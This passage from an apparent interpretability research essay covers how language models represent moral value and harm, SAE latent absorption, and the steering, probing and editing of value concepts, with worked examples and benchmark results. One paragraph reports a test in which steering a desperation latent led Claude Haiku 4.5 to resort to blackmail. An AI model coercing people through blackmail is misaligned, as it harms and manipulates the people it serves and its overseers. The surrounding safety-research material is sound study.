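A high correlation between readings doesn't mean that the directions nearly coincide. Suppose the moral and grammatical directions have a cosine of only 0.3, and the test sentences vary three times as much along the moral one. A sentence with moral value M and grammatical value G then gives these readings:

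moral reading = M + 0.3G

grammatical reading = G + 0.3M

If M and G are independent, the moral and grammatical readings correlate at 0.74. Morality accounts for 45% of the variance in the grammatical reading, while grammar accounts for 1% of the variance in the moral reading. A modest angle and a difference in strength are enough to produce the high correlation and the mostly one-way influence.

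Cho and colleagues also intervened on the moral direction d. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted twice the component:

x′ = x − 2(x·d) d

This reverses the component instead of removing it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings also improved. Its moral ratings got worse, while its ratings of things like the size of animals didn't change. So moral information interferes with its economic and grammatical judgements.

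The need to reverse the component suggests that the moral direction isn't the only source of this interference. If it were, reversing the component would make good deeds lower the economic ratings as much as they had raised them, and the ratings would be no more accurate than before. The improvement makes more sense if the model also stores moral value elsewhere and the reversed component cancels that copy. Cho and colleagues also mention redundancy as a possible reason why ordinary ablation failed.

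These results raise a third possibility besides a general concept of harm and a collection of specific ones. The model might have a direction that represents how good or bad something is in any respect, not only morally. A harm probe that picked up this direction could detect every unseen kind of harm, and so pass the transfer test, even if the model had no separate concept of harm. Researchers could check for this by running the probe on texts about things that are bad but harmless, such as a clumsy sentence or a shoddy chair.

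However, a single direction for all value is probably too simple, and partial overlap between separate kinds of value fits the evidence better. The readings for morality and economic value were positively correlated in the early layers of Qwen2.5 7B but strongly negatively correlated (−0.80) at layer 17, which one fixed scale of goodness wouldn't produce. In OLMo, the directions for sentiment and grammaticality belonged to the non-moral set whose mean similarity was close to zero.

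### How far angles can settle the question

The directions in the three studies measure different things, because the researchers contrasted different texts:

| | Texts contrasted | What the direction measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Moral and neutral sentences | Whether a text concerns a foundation |
| Yu and colleagues | Immoral acts and broken conventions | What sets one kind of wrong apart from ordinary rule-breaking |
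| Cho and colleagues | Good deeds and bad deeds | How good or bad an act is |

A nurse comforting a patient and a nurse stealing the patient's medication both fall under the topic of care, so they could lie close together along a direction for that topic. They would lie at opposite ends of a direction for goodness. A model could therefore have several distinct directions for moral topics and a single direction for moral judgement. A concept of harm that someone might want to edit is closer to moral judgement.

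The choice of texts matters even when two studies mean to measure the same thing. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the foundation directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 scenes that other researchers had written and validated. The two versions of each foundation's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, although at another layer, different foundations from the original dataset had a mean similarity of about 0.41. So the care direction may be more similar to the fairness direction from the same dataset than to the care direction from the other dataset. With only five scenes per foundation, the new directions are noisy, which would lower the similarity between datasets, but the result is still a reason not to treat one computed direction as the model's concept of care.

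The angles also depend on how the directions are computed. In the first layer of the smallest OLMo model, the mean similarity between foundations was 0.22 with probes and 0.41 with difference in means, which keeps more of what the foundations share. An SAE might treat that shared part differently from both methods, and the result would partly reflect the SAE itself, as with SAE designs that assume a certain geometry.

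The angles allow a rough prediction for the transfer test. If the differences in means for all six foundations have the same length and every pair has a similarity of 0.41, a direction computed from five foundations should respond to the sixth about 78% as strongly as to the five. That would be enough for a general moral probe to detect a kind of wrong absent from its training data. But the calculation gives the same result whether the shared part represents morality, emotion or general badness, and whether or not later layers use it.

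## What each explanation implies for editing a value concept

If the model has one harm direction and the SAE has spread it over many specific latents, an edit should target the direction, not the latents. If the model has only specific concepts of harm, it has no single harm direction to edit, and the latents may be better targets. Two small worked examples show how an edit designed for one case fails in the other.

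### An edit under the dictionary explanation

Suppose f1 is harm, f2 is poisoning, and the "poison" latent has fully absorbed harm, as in the earlier proof. A poisoning request has the activation f1 + f2. The "harm" latent does not activate on it, and the "poison" latent supplies both f1 and f2. A researcher wants to remove the harm signal but keep the topic.

The table shows the activation after each possible edit, with the SAE's reconstruction error added back:

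| | Harmful request with no specific latent | Poisoning request | Toxicology lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No edit** | f1 | f1 + f2 | f2 |
| **Set the "harm" latent to zero** | 0 | f1 + f2 | f2 |
| **Set the "poison" latent to zero** | f1 | 0 | −f1 |
| **Project out f1** | 0 | f2 | f2 |

Zeroing the "harm" latent has no effect on the poisoning request, because the latent is already at zero. Zeroing the "poison" latent removes both the harm signal and the topic. Only projecting out f1 removes the harm signal and keeps the topic, as the researcher wants.

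The −f1 left over in the lecture example is a side effect of absorption. The "poison" latent always adds the harm feature (f1) along with the poison feature (f2), so the SAE reconstructs the harmless lecture as f1 + f2, with an error of −f1. When the researcher removes the latent and adds the error back, only −f1 is left. The effect should be smaller in practice, because absorption weakens when the child feature (poison) often appears without its parent (harm).

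With partial absorption, zeroing the "harm" latent removes some of the harm signal. About 78% of it would remain in the poisoning request if δ were 0.78, the value that fitted the earlier toy experiment.

Absorption does less damage to edits that add the harm concept. The "harm" latent's decoder is still f1, so adding αf1 has the same effect on every request, including those in the gap. So inducing a concept with a latent is only weak evidence that the same latent can suppress it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which measured only induction, notes that suppression needs its own evaluation, even for dense directions.

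### An edit under the model explanation

Now take the model with 16 perpendicular kinds of harm and no shared direction. A probe along their normalised sum, w, detects harmful requests almost perfectly. Projecting w out of a poisoning request, whose activation is u₁, gives

u₁ − (u₁·w) w = u₁ − w/4

The removed part has length 1/4, so the edit leaves √(1 − 1/16), or about 97%, of the length. It will have little effect on any later layer that reads the poisoning direction itself. Removing a direction can therefore be a poor way to erase a concept, even if the direction classifies that concept perfectly.

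An obvious check, retraining a general harm probe, would miss this failure. After the edit, the activations for the 16 kinds average to zero, which is where the harmless requests lie, so no linear probe can put all 16 kinds on one side of a threshold and harmless requests on the other. A researcher who saw the probe fail might conclude that the edit had erased harm. Training a separate probe for each kind would show that the content was still there.

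If the SAE has a faithful latent for each kind, those latents are better targets than w. Zeroing the "poison" latent removes u₁ completely and doesn't affect the other 15 kinds. Removing all harm would require zeroing all 16 latents, and any kind the researcher overlooked would stay at full strength.

The exception, as in the earlier case of an assembled concept, is a model whose later layers read exactly w. Editing w would then be an excellent way to change the model's judgement of harm, though still a poor way to remove its knowledge of poisons. Researchers can't use probe accuracy to identify such a model, because w classifies equally well whether or not the later layers read exactly w.

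### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison of SAE latents with other ways of finding and adding a concept. They tested each method on 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, at two layers of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

For detection, each method had to recognise passages containing the concept, including hard cases where a related word appeared in another sense. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails on any of them scores close to zero.

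| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| **LoRA fine-tuning** | not tested | 0.615 |
| **ReFT-r1** | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| **Difference in means** | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| **SAE latent chosen by its label** | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| **SAE latent chosen with labelled examples** | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| **Linear probe** | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

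The labelled latents were poor at detecting the concepts named in their own labels. But when the researchers used labelled examples to pick the best latent in the same SAE, it scored 0.917. Poor labels therefore explain much of the deficit. If absorption had scattered most of these concepts over many latents, no single latent should have done so well. The task may also have been easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

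Better detection didn't bring better steering. The linear probe matched difference in means at detection but had less than half its steering score, and latents chosen for detection steered slightly worse than those chosen by label. This fits the warning from the 16-kinds example, but a probe can also steer badly because it uses the direction that best separates the examples, which may not be the direction along which the concept changes the activations.

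*CausalDetox* (2026) reports a similar result for attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Removing the heads with the largest estimated causal effect on toxicity steadily reduced toxicity and left the model's text intact. Removing the heads that a probe ranked highest changed toxicity erratically, and the text deteriorated badly once 36 heads were gone.

AxBench provides little evidence about absorption because it tests steering by adding a concept, and gaps matter mainly when removing one. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their concept list leans towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas, so the benchmark is a weak guide to editing a value.

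### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They distinguish input latents, which respond to certain tokens, from output latents, which make the model produce certain tokens. Few latents do both well. Input latents are common in early layers and output latents in late ones.

The output score, which is used to find output latents, measures how much more likely the model becomes to produce one of the tokens a latent's decoder vector should promote when that latent is amplified on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". An input latent that responded to the word "primary" had an output score near zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying an output latent for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

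On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. At layer 31, about three-quarters of that improvement was already present in their own unfiltered run, and the filter added the rest.

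The filter also drops every concept whose latent scores too low, while the published scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. Someone who needs to edit the concept of harm can't skip it because its latent scores too low. A low output score would still be a useful warning that a particular latent is the wrong target.

Later papers differ on the best way to choose latents for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by how they change the model's confidence in its next tokens, and this beat the output score in three models. *From Input to Output* (2026) combined evidence about what activates a latent with evidence about what it does. On Gemma-2-2B, this did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies the output score did slightly worse than no filter. The steering score without a filter was only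 0.140, so steering was still weak with the combined method.

A latent's strongest examples can also be a poor guide to whether editing it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, that both seem to represent the colour green. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first changed its answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second did nothing. The second turned out to matter for colour codes in web pages. In ten sets of such lookalikes, a language model shown only each latent's strongest examples did little better than chance at picking the one that would steer the model's output. Adding information about which later latents each one feeds into helped modestly.

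The same update tested several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Only one could make the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario, and the others seemed to represent talk about desperation. Similarly, a "harmful request" latent could well represent discussion of harm and play no part in the model's judgement.

### Groups of latents

If the dictionary explanation is right, a researcher could try to cover the gaps by editing the general latent together with its children, but the available results suggest this is hard to do cleanly.

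*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used SAE latents to make models less toxic. In Gemma, switching from an SAE with about 16,000 latents to one with 65,000 split the toxicity latents into narrower ones and weakened the edit. Since Gemma hadn't changed, the edit must have weakened because of the SAE or the choice of latents. The edit damaged GPT-2's fluency but left Gemma's largely intact.

Steering more latents at once doesn't reliably work better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways of ranking latents on three steering tasks, and none of the rankings gave steadily better results as more latents were included. Beyond some number, latents with little effect or the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

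The side effects can be just as irregular. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) set groups of latents to fixed values in LlavaGuard, a safety model for images and text, then ran a classifier on the latents. With one latent fixed, the classifier labelled every harmless sample as explicitly harmful. With four or eight, it labelled almost none that way, but with 16 it again labelled all of them as explicitly harmful. With four or eight fixed, it also failed to label any implicitly harmful sample as implicitly harmful, though it may have labelled some as explicitly harmful. The same procedure produced only gradual changes in Qwen3.5-9B, so a group size that is safe in one model can't be assumed safe in another.

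Edits to one value can also spill over into others. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) found this when steering values with SAE latents in small Gemma and Llama models. Steering with prompts had the same problem, so the SAE can't be the only cause. If values share part of their representation, as the moral foundations seem to, editing one would affect the others with any method.

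In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) conclude from tests including refusal that a group of latents may clearly change a behaviour without completely controlling it.

### Editing the training data

Researchers can also use latents to guide an edit without editing the latents themselves. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used them to decide which of a reward model's training examples to change. A reward model scores answers so that training can push a chat model towards the better ones, and it learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked one as preferred.

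One study trained a Top-K SAE with 16,384 latents on a reward model's activations and looked for latents that fired much more on preferred answers than on rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated the best candidates for relevance to safety and gave 32 of them the top rating. For each answer, the study subtracted the per-token activation of the unsafe latents from that of the safe ones, then scored each pair by how much higher the result was for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. A low score suggests that the label may be wrong or that the pair teaches little about safety.

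Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised the safety score of a 1-billion-parameter reward model from 92.3 to 94.2, and of a 3-billion-parameter model from 94.9 to 96.5. Scores for ordinary chat also rose slightly. Removing pairs at random left the smaller model with a safety score between 91.2 and 93.0, so the gain is probably real but small. Removing more than 4% gave no further benefit.

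The reverse experiment had a much larger effect. When the researchers swapped the labels on the 5% of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety score fell to 71.8, while its chat score stayed at 91.3. Choosing pairs by the reward model's own scores lowered safety to 77.7 but also cut the chat score to 57.5. The 32 latents evidently distinguish safety from general quality. This result doesn't show that the reward model has a single concept of safety, because 32 latents for different kinds of harm could produce the same result.

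Gaps in what a latent responds to matter less here than in a direct edit. If the "harm" latent fails to activate on text about poison, it doesn't matter as long as the "poison" latent is also among the 32, and retraining can change the model regardless of how it represents harm. But if none of the 32 latents responds to some kind of harm, mislabelled pairs of that kind will tend to score near zero and stay in the data. Shi and colleagues report overall safety scores, which wouldn't reveal this. They also tested only the reward models, not a chat model trained with them.

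### Choosing a target

Anyone editing a value will probably have to choose a target without a full account of how the model works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms towards research likely to help safety within 18 months. The practical options make different assumptions, and each has a characteristic way of failing:

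| | What it assumes | How it fails | Check that would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dense direction** | The kinds of harm share a direction, or later layers read their sum | It changes a probe's reading but not the model's judgement, or misses some kinds | Compute it without one kind of harm, then measure the model's judgement of that kind after the edit |
| **Group of latents** | The group covers the concept, and its decoders contain little else | It misses requests on which the whole group is silent, and removes topics along with harm | Test the edit on requests where no latent in the group fires, and on harmless texts about the same topics |
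| **Subspace of several directions** | The researcher has examples of every kind that matters | It leaves an unlisted kind intact, or erases knowledge the model needs | Train a new probe for each kind, and test harmless questions about the same subjects |
| **Retraining** | The training data cover the cases that matter | The model learns a new response to familiar cases and keeps its old judgement elsewhere | Test kinds of harm and types of task that were absent from training |

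A subspace removes every known kind of harm at once, but it is the better choice only when the aim is to remove the content itself. In the model with 16 separate kinds, a subspace built from 15 of them erases those 15 completely and leaves the sixteenth untouched. If the model also has a shared harm direction as strong as each specific one, the subspace removes most of the harm signal from the sixteenth kind too. The single difference-in-means direction discussed earlier removes at least as much of that signal, and it doesn't erase the model's information about the other 15.

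Nor does removing a larger subspace guarantee a larger change in behaviour, as the removal of all 55 harm directions from Llama showed.

Retraining makes the fewest assumptions about geometry, and in AxBench, fine-tuning steered far better than SAE latents or difference in means. But changes to weights can have wide side effects. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) edits some of the weights in Llama 3 8B and normally uses the edited version only when a detector finds toxicity. Using the edited weights on every input improved detoxification by at most 2% but reduced instruction-following by 89% on the paper's measure. The detector avoids most of that damage, but the edit can then work only on inputs the detector recognises. If the detector were a single "harmful request" latent, it would miss the request about poisoning the dog.
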